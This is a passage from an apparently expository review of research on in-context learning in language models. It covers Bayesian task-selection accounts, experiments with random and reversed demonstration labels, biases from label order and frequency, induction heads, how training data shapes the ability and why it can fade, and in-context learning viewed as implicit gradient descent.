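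Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a task. If pretraining supplies a fixed list of familiar tasks, then demonstrations can only select from the list, and a model that learns a new rule from a prompt would refute the account. But a task could also be as general as "replace each word according to whatever table the prompt sets out". A model with that task on its list could learn a table nobody had written before, and it would still be doing Bayesian inference. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor and also handled kinds of function absent from their training. The Bayesian formula is therefore compatible with task learning. The retrieval account also needs the list to be narrow, which the formula does not support.

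Tong and colleagues offer another way round the zero. They accept that a model can never select an unsupported task as a whole, but point out that it may be able to carry the task out in steps. Suppose the task is to apply $f_0$, then $f_1$, and so on up to $f_{K-1}$, and that pretraining covered each step. The model can then identify every step from demonstrations of that step. With $N$ demonstrations, the total error is at most

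$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[ \beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k \right]$$

In this bound, $\alpha_k$ measures how quickly the demonstrations distinguish step $k$ from the alternatives, $\beta_k$ covers difficulties that more demonstrations don't reduce, such as a low prior, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the gap between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one. The errors add up, so one unfamiliar step can make the total error large.

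They tried this on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model they had trained on six-digit addition, with seven-digit addition as the new task. One plan broke the task into operations the model had been trained on, including six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplication by 10. The model's confidence in the correct result stayed fairly steady from step to step. Another plan included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, and the model did worse with it than when asked for the answer directly. The researchers supplied the plan in both cases, so these results don't show whether a model can find one by itself from a few demonstrations.

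Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that models often fail to combine skills shown in the prompt. In one of their nine tasks, an asterisk before two words meant "give the opposites", so "\* Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words meant "swap them". The query had both symbols, and the prompt contained examples of each operation alone and some of the two combined. More combined examples helped, but more examples of the single operations usually lowered accuracy. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell 7.5% as their number rose from 2 to 30 per operation. The models seemed to match the query to any example with a similar symbol and then perform only that operation.

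All 12 models were open and most are now old, so we can infer little from this about the best systems of 2026. But it does show that a model can have the parts without being able to combine them.

### Demonstrations with random labels

If demonstrations only point to a known task, they may not need to be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They used six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, with two methods each, and counted these as 12 models. The direct method chooses the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method chooses the label that makes the input most probable.

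Min and colleagues used 26 datasets, 16 of them classification tasks such as detecting hate speech and 10 of them multiple-choice tests. To save money, they tested GPT-3 and one other large model on only six datasets. They compared prompts with no demonstrations, prompts with 16 correctly labeled demonstrations, and prompts with 16 demonstrations whose labels they drew at random from the possible answers.

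Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models kept most of the benefit of having demonstrations. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 8 to 16 also helped little, whereas in ordinary training, a similar increase in labelled data usually helps a lot.

Min and colleagues then changed other features of the demonstrations on nine of the datasets to find out where the benefit came from. The table compares the first two changes with the random-label prompts.

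| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Use random sentences from unrelated text as inputs | Loss of 3–16 points in three of the four set-ups |
| Use random English words as labels | Loss of 5–16 points with the direct method, 0–2 with the channel method |
| Show only the inputs, or only the labels | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

The prompt needed to show what the inputs looked like, what the possible answers were, and that an answer follows each input. The most extreme result was for MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 further trained on prompts full of demonstrations. Using the direct method, it kept 95% of their benefit in classification when the demonstrations were random sentences with random labels.

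We would expect this if demonstrations locate a task. A prompt with 16 film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", is clearly about sentiment even if half the labels are wrong, and a model that already associates praise with "positive" can then label a new review. This also fits Xie and colleagues' point that the inputs are themselves evidence about the task. If so, misleading inputs should do harm even when their labels are right, and *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports this effect. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews to be labelled positive or negative, correct demonstrations whose inputs differed in style from the query sometimes made models perform worse than they did with no demonstrations.

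Min and colleagues said that whether models learn at test time depends on what "learning" means. Their findings suggest that models don't learn new tasks if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the prompt, but models do learn if the word also covers adapting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the format.

### Why the labels still matter

Labels had some effect in this experiment, although people often cite it as proof that models ignore them. Random labels are a mild disturbance because, with two possible answers, about half of them are still right. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points on classification. It still did better than with no demonstrations, but a model that ignored the pairing of inputs and labels would have lost nothing. The averages also hide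 some large effects. On a dataset of financial news, random labels alone lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

Another problem is that corrupting the labels can't lower a model's accuracy much if that accuracy is already close to chance. Min and colleagues mention in a footnote that three of their models, used with the direct method, were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets.

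Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, went over the same ground with 17 classification datasets. They varied the share $s$ of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$ measures how sensitive a model is to correct labels. In their set-up it averaged about 0.31, so changing all the labels from correct to wrong would lower accuracy by roughly 31 points. The slope varied between datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J scored up to 80 points lower with all labels wrong than with all of them right. Where the slope was under 0.1, the model could barely do the task. Yoo and colleagues used the direct method and plain accuracy, and they found that the channel method made models less sensitive to labels. This helps explain why the two groups'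 graphs look so different.

The hate speech result needs some caution because most texts in that dataset are not hateful. Making every label wrong therefore also changes how often each label appears in the prompt, and models are sensitive to that frequency. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in several such datasets, the slope was 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and 0.31 for GPT-J, so label frequency accounts for some but not most of the effect.

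They also replaced meaningful labels such as "positive" and "negative" with letters, numbers or random words, while keeping the pairing consistent. Models did better with these than with the real labels assigned at random. A model can't learn from pretraining that "B" means a good review in this particular prompt. It must get that from the demonstrations and retain it until the query. This is temporary memory of a new pairing, although the distinction between good and bad reviews was already learned in pretraining. From 2023 on, other researchers ran a harder test of this memory, using prompts that consistently reverse the familiar labels.

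### Label frequency and order

Demonstrations can also push a model towards an answer regardless of the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) identified three biases in GPT-3. The model favours labels that occur often in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in its training text. When three positive film reviews came first and a negative one last, a 2.7-billion-parameter version classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. On a test of factual knowledge with four demonstrations, half of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although a repeat was correct for only about a quarter of the questions.

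The order of the examples alone could determine whether a prompt worked. With the same four film reviews in different orders, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on models of several sizes and saw a similar spread. They found no order that worked well across all the models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% on the next size down. The rankings of the orders on GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

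Larger models are less sensitive to the order of examples on easy tasks. Across different orders, the standard deviation of the full GPT-3's scores was only 0.6 points on the film reviews, but 7.3 on a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. *Order Matters* (2025) still treats the choice of order as an open problem.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a simple correction. They keep the demonstrations but put "N/A" in place of the query, which should make all labels equally likely. In one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then divide each label's probability for a real query by its probability for the empty one:

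$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{demonstrations}, x)}{p(y \mid \text{demonstrations}, \text{N/A})}$$

A review now has to exceed 61.8% to count as positive. This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. The result supports the view that demonstrations locate a task, because it suggests that the model could already tell the reviews apart and only had its threshold in the wrong place. In one prompt, moving the threshold from 50% to 68% was enough to reach 94% accuracy. But Lu and colleagues found that accuracy still varied considerably between example orders after the correction, so a misplaced threshold can't explain all of the variation.

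Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested an extreme case of label frequency. Six models of up to 8 billion parameters had to label descriptions of dogs and cats. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on dogs fell to between 0 and 12%, compared with 51 to 86% for balanced labels. This is consistent with the Bayesian account, since eight identical answers are good evidence that the answer is always "cat". Liu then used five nonsense words as labels, in no meaningful pattern. The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because nonsense labels match no concept from training and so should not stop the model from giving sensible answers. That conclusion seems premature, because training text could easily teach the pattern "the answer is one of the words in this position".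 The result does rule out a model that retrieves the task "name the animal" and then ignores the labels. It also explains why random labels reduced accuracy so little in Min and colleagues' experiments, where the correct answers were still among the labels shown.

The effect of order is a more serious problem for the Bayesian account. In the example with the cities, each demonstration multiplies the odds by four, and the product is the same in any order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a formal test. If examples are independent draws from one source, a Bayesian learner must treat them as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Its average prediction must therefore stay the same after it generates more examples itself and takes them into account. Falck and colleagues found that Llama 2, Mistral,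 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated this in at least some settings, mostly when generating long runs of examples, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

A defender of the account can reply that ordinary text is not exchangeable. Recent sentences usually help predict the next word more than distant ones do, so a good Bayesian model of web text should be sensitive to order, and may remain so in prompts where this lowers accuracy. Xie and colleagues saw accuracy vary by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same examples in GINC, where the training text was Bayesian by construction. The reply preserves the account but weakens it, because a theory that allows any amount of order sensitivity predicts much less.

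The effect of example order is no easier to explain if the model learns the rule from the examples. Lu and colleagues note that fine-tuned models typically vary by less than one point when researchers restart training from different random settings. A model that had learned what makes a review positive shouldn't fall to chance accuracy because two examples swapped places. The model could resemble a learner that sees each example once and gives the latest one too much weight, which would explain its bias toward the last label but would also make it a rather poor learner.

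## How training produces the ability to use context, and how the ability can fade (2022–2026)

OpenAI did not train GPT-3 to use demonstrations, so the ability must come from some combination of next-token prediction, the training text and the network's design. To find out how, researchers have examined language models at many points during training. They have also trained toy models, which are small networks, on artificial data that they control.

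### How an induction head continues a repeated pattern

The best-understood mechanism for using context is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe in detail. When a text contains A B … A, an induction head makes B more probable as the next token. Suppose that A is the 5th token and B the 6th, and that A comes up again as the 40th. The process then has four steps:

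1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5 and adds a record of A to the vector for B.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key for position 6 from that vector, so the key encodes "the token before this one was A".
3. At position 40, the induction head computes a query from A. This query matches the key at position 6, so the head gives that position most of its attention.
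4. The value at position 6 carries the identity of B. The head adds it to the vector at position 40, which raises B's probability.

The induction head depends on a previous-token head in a lower layer, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to build one. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads, during the second pass, attend to the token that came next in the first and copy it. The model can't have memorised a random sequence, so it must get which token followed which from the key-value cache, and its weights supply only the lookup procedure.

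A head that only repeats what followed an earlier arrow would fail on the fruit prompt, because it would promote "pomme", "banane" and "citron", which are all wrong answers. Olsson and colleagues suggest that many heads can also match tokens that are similar in meaning or function. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that attended to the corresponding next word in an English sentence while the model processed its French and German translations. Another head worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line has a month or a colour, and a fruit or an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Both heads also copied random sequences.

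### A sudden change early in training

To measure how much a model gains from context, Olsson and colleagues compared its average loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. This measure includes any help from earlier text, such as names and topic, so it is much broader than few-shot accuracy. In models with more than one layer, the difference stayed below 0.15 nats (a unit of surprisal) until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average.

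Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall training loss. The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from copying. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, they got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because each earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

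Olsson and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether induction heads cause the improvement in using context or merely appear at the same time. They changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token, which removes the need for a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models gained much more from long contexts than before, and deeper models improved earlier in training. They also removed individual heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all of the measured benefit from context came from induction heads. In small models that also had feed-forward layers (which process each token's vector separately), removing induction heads reduced the benefit, but interactions between the two kinds of layer made the heads' contribution harder to measure.

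They did not remove heads from their large models and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training, so the evidence for these models is mainly that induction heads appear at the right time. The network might first learn to combine heads across layers during the same window, and induction heads might be only one result. The mechanism could also change after 5 billion tokens even if the score stays constant. Niu, Dutta and colleagues cite later work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) that attributes the larger role in few-shot tasks to heads that carry task vectors, some of which begin as induction heads.

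In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) mathematically analyzed a modified transformer on a minimal task. Their results give some idea of why induction heads take time to appear. They found that changes along only three directions in the space of possible weights accounted for the head's formation. Formation time grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple it.

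### Copying in open language models

The Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, allow a more detailed check on real text because their developers published copies saved throughout training. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave them a sequence of random tokens, some unrelated tokens, and then the start of the sequence again. When the repeated part and the unrelated part were each ten tokens long, the 70-million-parameter model predicted the next token correctly 4.8% of the time, the 160-million-parameter model 51.8%, and the 410-million-parameter model 99.3%.

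In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, this ability appeared between training steps 512 and 1,000, out of 143,000. All-or-nothing scoring explains some other apparent leaps, but it can't fully explain this one, because the log probability of the correct token also jumped. Pythia has no saved copies between those steps, so the change could look gradual if measured more often.

Copying was less reliable for rare tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token was from its number in the tokenizer's vocabulary, since the tokenizer generally assigns low numbers to common strings. Accuracy fell as this number rose, with a correlation of about −0.7 or stronger in several models. The gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training, then levelled off at around step 20,000, and was about as large in big models as in small ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the models neither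 recite memorised text nor run a symbolic algorithm that works for any A and B. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second is less so, because a general copying procedure would also make mistakes if the network had poor vectors for tokens it had rarely seen.

Their other tests show that models that copy almost perfectly can still fail to infer a simple rule. In one test, each demonstration listed four random words and then repeated the word from a fixed position. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% when the rule was "give the first word" and 90.1% for the last word, but only 22.4% for the second and 29.7% for the third. Picking one of the four at random would score 25%. These models are weak by 2026 standards. Word-for-word translation, which needs knowledge from the weights as well as the pattern in the prompt, improved gradually through much of training and with model size.

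### Training data that rewards looking back

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) examined whether the statistics of the training data could explain why training builds heads like these. They trained a 12-layer toy transformer on Omniglot, the handwritten characters from Santoro and colleagues' memory experiments. Unlike in those experiments, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either learn the labels in its weights or find a similar character in the context and copy its label.

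Each training sequence had eight labelled images followed by a query image for the network to label. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight came from the query's class, and three from one other class so that the most frequent label would not give the answer away. The other sequences contained random images. Chan and colleagues then tested the two strategies separately:

- **Context only:** the network saw two characters absent from training, with four drawings of each and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Guessing scores 50%.
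- **Weights only:** the network saw familiar characters with their usual labels, but none from the query's class. Guessing usually scores 1 in 1,600.

A higher share of bursty sequences made the network better at using context and worse at recalling labels from its weights. With 90% of sequences bursty, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800, had the same effect, as did giving a class several possible labels or making its images more varied. Language has similar properties. "Dursley" is rare in English, but once it has appeared in a book it is likely to reappear soon, so a model can predict it better by using the earlier text than by memorising how often the name occurs.

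Skewed frequencies had a different effect. In language, a few words are very common and a great many are rare, roughly following Zipf's law:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

Here $x$ is an item's rank, with 1 for the most common, and $\alpha$ sets the skew. At $\alpha = 0$, where all classes are equally common, the network used context but learned almost no labels in its weights. More skew reduced its use of context. Around $\alpha = 1$, close to the value for natural languages, it performed well both at memorising the ten most common classes and at using context for new ones. With 12,800 classes and $\alpha = 1$, those ten make up about 29% of all items, so they appear often enough to memorise, while thousands of other classes are too rare.

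Like Santoro and colleagues' network, the one Chan and colleagues studied held new pairings in temporary memory and used a matching procedure it had learned through repeated use throughout training. Chan and colleagues nevertheless present their results as evidence against the view that models only draw on examples from training.

The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, never did better than guessing on the context test, although an LSTM did very well on Xie and colleagues' artificial text. This may be because a network can choose among five familiar concepts by keeping a running summary, but has to recover one particular character-label pairing to label a new character.

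### When the ability fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. The network learned to use context, then gradually lost this ability while its recall from the weights improved. The decline is surprising because the context always contained the answer, so using it was enough to solve the training task. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the decline.

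Making the network deeper did not reliably stop the ability from fading, but adding classes or widening the layers slowed the decline. A moderate skew in class frequencies delayed both the rise and the fall, while with a stronger skew ($\alpha = 2$) the ability never appeared. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the fading within the period tested, though the network then learned little or nothing in its weights. Singh and colleagues suspected that using context and memorising labels in the weights compete for space inside the network. They suggested that the network might end up relying on its weights because attention always blends several entries from the context, which can make a copied label slightly less certain than a memorised one.

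The researchers saw the same rise and fall when they replaced the images with token vectors from Meta's LLaMA models, but the task was still to match items to labels. They did not test full language models, and said nobody had yet documented the effect in them. The larger Pythia models could still copy random tokens almost perfectly at the end of training, which is some evidence against a similar loss at that scale. Language also contains many rare items, which slowed the decline in the toy networks.

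### Two strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) revised this account in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* by examining the final state of such a network. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences with two labelled images and a query. After long training, the network barely beat guessing when the correct label was missing from the context. When the label was present but attached to the wrong image, it was 98.7% accurate, against 50% for guessing. The network had learned in its weights which label belonged to which image, but it used the context as a list of possible answers. The language models that coped well with Min and colleagues' random labels may have done something similar.

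The network used nearly the same second layer for both strategies. At first, as in an ordinary induction circuit, heads in the first layer attended to the preceding token and passed the second layer information about which image came before each label. Later, the first-layer heads attended to the current token instead, while the second-layer heads still picked out a label and copied it. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, all but those from the very start of training behaved almost as before. The strategies therefore compete for the first layer but cooperate in building the second, hence the term "coopetition".

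An experiment by Singh and colleagues helps explain why the network learned to use context even though it later stopped doing so. When they reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only context could give the answer, training stalled for a long time. Training was fast once they supplied the second layer from a network that had finished training on fixed labels. The network therefore learned to use context more easily when context was not the only way to find the answer.

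They summarised the interaction in a small mathematical model, which in simplified form minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (L_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,L_{\text{weights}} + \alpha\, C$$

$L_{\text{context}}$ and $L_{\text{weights}}$ are the errors of the two strategies, and $C$ is a penalty for running both at once, scaled by $\alpha$. Because the errors are multiplied, one good strategy can be enough to make the loss low. If $\mu$ is above zero, using context always leaves some loss, and the slower weight-based strategy eventually replaces it. If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy, using context, takes over and persists.

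This suggested that the ability would last if the network could match the query to the context as accurately as it could recall from memory. Singh and colleagues tested this by making one of the images in the context identical to the query, instead of another drawing of the same character. The network then kept using context, and so did a 12-layer network for as long as they trained it. This result makes fading less likely in language models, because a repeated word in text is often exactly the same token. But the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt rarely contain the query, so this argument is stronger for copying than for few-shot tasks.

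### Models trained on DNA

If the statistics of the data matter more than language itself, a model trained on other natural sequences should also learn from examples. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* using Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA. The largest has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens.

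They wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits, such as flipping every bit or shifting the string to the right. For Evo2, they replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen DNA letters. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, a right shift turns ACACAAAA into AACACAAA. For Qwen3, a family of language models, they used two random digits. Each prompt gave 1 to 128 examples of a rule, followed by a string not among them.

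Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got over 40% right and Qwen3-14B got nearly 35%. A baseline that always gave the most common output in the prompt did worse and didn't improve with more examples, so the models must have been using the query. The result also extends beyond pure transformers, since Evo2 combines attention with convolutional layers.

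Breslow and colleagues avoid ranking the two model families. Evo2 scored 62.5% on copying a string unchanged and Qwen3 scored 12.5%, but each figure comes from only eight trials, and Qwen3 copies easily when the prompt has familiar arrows and line breaks. Qwen3's scores also rose sharply when the researchers used actual 0s and 1s, which they attributed to bit strings in its training text.

Breslow and colleagues regard the results as direct evidence of task learning, because the rules don't depend on the meanings of words. Evo2 certainly did not learn bit-string puzzles from the web, but DNA contains many repeats, so its training may have taught it to copy and compare strings. The researchers suggest that Evo2 did worse than Qwen3 on simple shifts because mutations that shift a DNA sequence are rare. If so, the rules Evo2 can learn from a prompt still depend on which operations were useful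 in training.

### How many tasks a model must see

It is hard to say how new these rules were to Evo2. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by training a toy transformer on linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The prompt gave up to 16 examples, each pairing an input $x$, also eight numbers, with an output $y = w \cdot x$ plus random noise. The researchers trained the network on a fixed set of $M$ tasks and then tested it on new ones.

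They compared it with two ideal methods. The first is Bayesian selection from the $M$ training tasks, which averages them according to how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

The other is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that works out $w$ from the examples without any list:

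$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

$X$ and $y$ hold the example inputs and outputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, which is 0.25 in the main experiments.

For example, suppose training contained only the slopes 1 and −1, and the prompt shows the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line of slope 2. At $x = 3$, the list method uses slope 1, the closest on its list, and predicts 3. Ridge regression calculates a slope of $10/5.25 \approx 1.9$ and predicts about 5.7, close to the true value of 6.

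With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the list method, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number grew, it moved towards ridge regression. The threshold lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, or about 16,000 to 33,000. More training on the same tasks brought the network closer to the list method below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the network solved new tasks about as well as possible, even though the list method would have given a lower training loss and the network had seen each training task thousands of times.

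Below the threshold, a smaller version of the network also showed a kind of transience, in that it first approached ridge regression and then moved back towards the list. Above the threshold, the researchers saw no such reversal, even when they trained four times as long. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, while making the smaller network deeper or wider raised it, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more tasks.

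This is strong evidence against a general claim that transformers can only retrieve tasks from training. The same architecture, trained in the same way, either retrieved training tasks or solved new ones, depending on how varied its training data was. Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, but only relative to a prior limited to the training tasks. Ridge regression is itself the best Bayesian method under a broader prior that allows any $w$ but favours small values, so the network had in effect replaced the narrow prior with the broad one.

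The new tasks were still all linear, so the network had learned to fit any member of a family after seeing many members of it. Web text may well contain enough translation or classification tasks for the same thing to happen, but there is no agreed way to count them, and the figure of 16,000 tasks for eight-number regression can't be converted into one for language. A language model could also be above the threshold for one family of tasks and below it for another, and would then learn some rules from a prompt and only retrieve others.

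## A learning algorithm inside the forward pass (2022–2026)

After Raventós and colleagues trained their network on enough tasks, its predictions nearly matched those of ridge regression on the examples in its prompt. A network can do this with fixed weights, just as a spreadsheet's line-fitting function can fit a new line to new data without the function itself changing. A transformer's weights could encode a fitting procedure that uses the examples as data. In 2022 several groups argued that transformers do this, and some identified the procedure as gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

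### Regression from examples in the prompt

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 9.5-million-parameter transformer with GPT-2's design on linear regression, without any text. For each prompt, they drew a hidden list of 20 random numbers, $w$, and random inputs $x_i$ of 20 numbers each. They then computed the outputs $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ without noise. The network predicted each output from its input and the earlier input-output pairs. Training used prompts from 32 million different lists.

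Least squares, the standard method, makes no error with 20 or more examples, because each example supplies one equation and 20 equations are enough to find 20 unknown numbers. The network's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

Memorised tasks can't explain this. If the network had picked the best match among its 32 million training lists, its error would have been about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 lists, where the best match would leave an error of about 0.5. This network did nearly as well as the original.

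They also tested prompts unlike those in training. In one test, the numbers in each position had the same sign in every example, but could have a different sign in the query. A method that looks for similar examples would do badly here, but the network's error with 40 examples was only 0.004. When the inputs were three times their usual size, its error rose to 0.58, while least squares would still have been exact. The network had therefore learned a procedure that worked well near its training range, rather than the general formula.

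Garg and colleagues then trained separate networks on three other kinds of function:

| Hidden function | Examples | Network's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 of 20 inputs mattering | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision tree with four levels | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Small neural network | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training a network of the same shape) |

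The comparison on decision trees favors the transformer, which had trained on many trees of the same kind, while XGBoost started from scratch with every prompt. These trees depend only on whether each input is positive or negative. When the researchers gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, its error fell to 0.31.

Many methods are accurate when data is plentiful, so a low error is not enough to identify the method a network uses. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) therefore tested transformers on prompts for which the standard methods give different predictions. In their problems $w$ had eight numbers, so with fewer than eight examples infinitely many choices of $w$ fit perfectly. Least squares conventionally picks the $w$ whose numbers have the smallest sum of squares. A 16-layer transformer made nearly the same predictions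 as least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01. Nearest-neighbour methods and a single pass of gradient descent matched the transformer much less closely.

When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the network's predictions shifted towards those of ridge regression. The penalty that best matched them was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the numbers in $w$. Ridge regression with that penalty is also the best Bayesian method for these problems, as it was in Raventós and colleagues' experiments.

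The method also depended on how many layers the network had. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist for two of these methods, letting a fixed number of transformer layers carry out one step of gradient descent or update a ridge regression solution to include one more example. The proof doesn't show whether training finds those weights. To look for signs of the computation in trained networks, they used probes, which are small networks trained to read a quantity from another network's internal vectors. One probe recovered $X^\top y$, the sum of each input multiplied by its output, from around layer 7. Another recovered the least-squares estimate of $w$ from around layer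 12, which matches the order in which one would calculate the two quantities by hand.

If this is right, the later layers hold an estimate of the rule as well as traces of the examples, and that estimate would be a temporary memory of something learned from the prompt. But a probe can recover information that the network never uses, and Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### Linear attention as one step of learning

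In a simplified form of attention, storing examples and learning from them are the same calculation. This form, called linear attention, leaves out the exponential and the scaling to a total of one, and multiplies each value by the plain product of its key with the query:

$$o = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q = Mq$$

The matrix $M$ does not depend on the query, so a linear attention layer can add each pair to $M$ as it arrives, discard the pair, and answer later queries by multiplying them by $M$. Ordinary attention can't be condensed exactly this way, because it takes the exponential of each key's dot product with the query. Its cache therefore keeps every pair.

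Now suppose that we want to train a small linear model $W$ to return $v_i$ when given $k_i$. Half the summed squared error and its gradient are

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \|W k_i - v_i\|^2, \qquad \nabla L(W) = \sum_i (W k_i - v_i)\,k_i^\top$$

If $W$ starts at zero, the gradient is $-\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, which is $-M$. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so one step of size 1 takes $W$ to $M$. A linear attention layer therefore gives the same answer as a linear model after one training step on the pairs in the context.

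Take the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with the values 2 and −1. Then

$$M = 2\,(1,0) + (-1)\,(0,1) = (2,-1)$$

The queries $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ correctly return 2 and −1. The query $(1,1)$ matches neither key exactly, but it returns $2 - 1 = 1$, the value that the linear rule behind the two pairs predicts.

Both stored values come back intact because the keys are at right angles. If we replace the second pair with the key $(1,1)$ and the value 1, we get

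$$M = 2\,(1,0) + 1\,(1,1) = (3,1)$$

The query $(1,0)$ now returns 3 instead of 2, because it also picks up the value stored under the overlapping key. The query $(1,1)$ returns 4 instead of 1. One gradient step is not enough here, but repeated smaller steps would approach $W = (2,-1)$, which fits both pairs. Ordinary attention would also fail on this example, since the query $(1,0)$ matches both keys equally well and would return the average of their values, 1.5.

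Garg and colleagues had included almost the same calculation among their baselines. They estimated $w$ by averaging the products $y_i x_i$, which amounts to one gradient step from zero. This estimate did far worse than their transformer, so the transformer must have been doing something better than a single gradient step.

### Fast weights

The idea of a matrix that a network writes and reads while it processes a sequence is much older than the transformer. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "slow" network, which changes only in training, that sets the weights of a second, "fast" network from moment to moment. In 2016 Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave a recurrent network a matrix of fast weights to help it recall its recent states. At each step the old contents fade a little and the network adds the product of its current state with itself:

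$$A_t = \lambda A_{t-1} + \eta\, h_t h_t^\top$$

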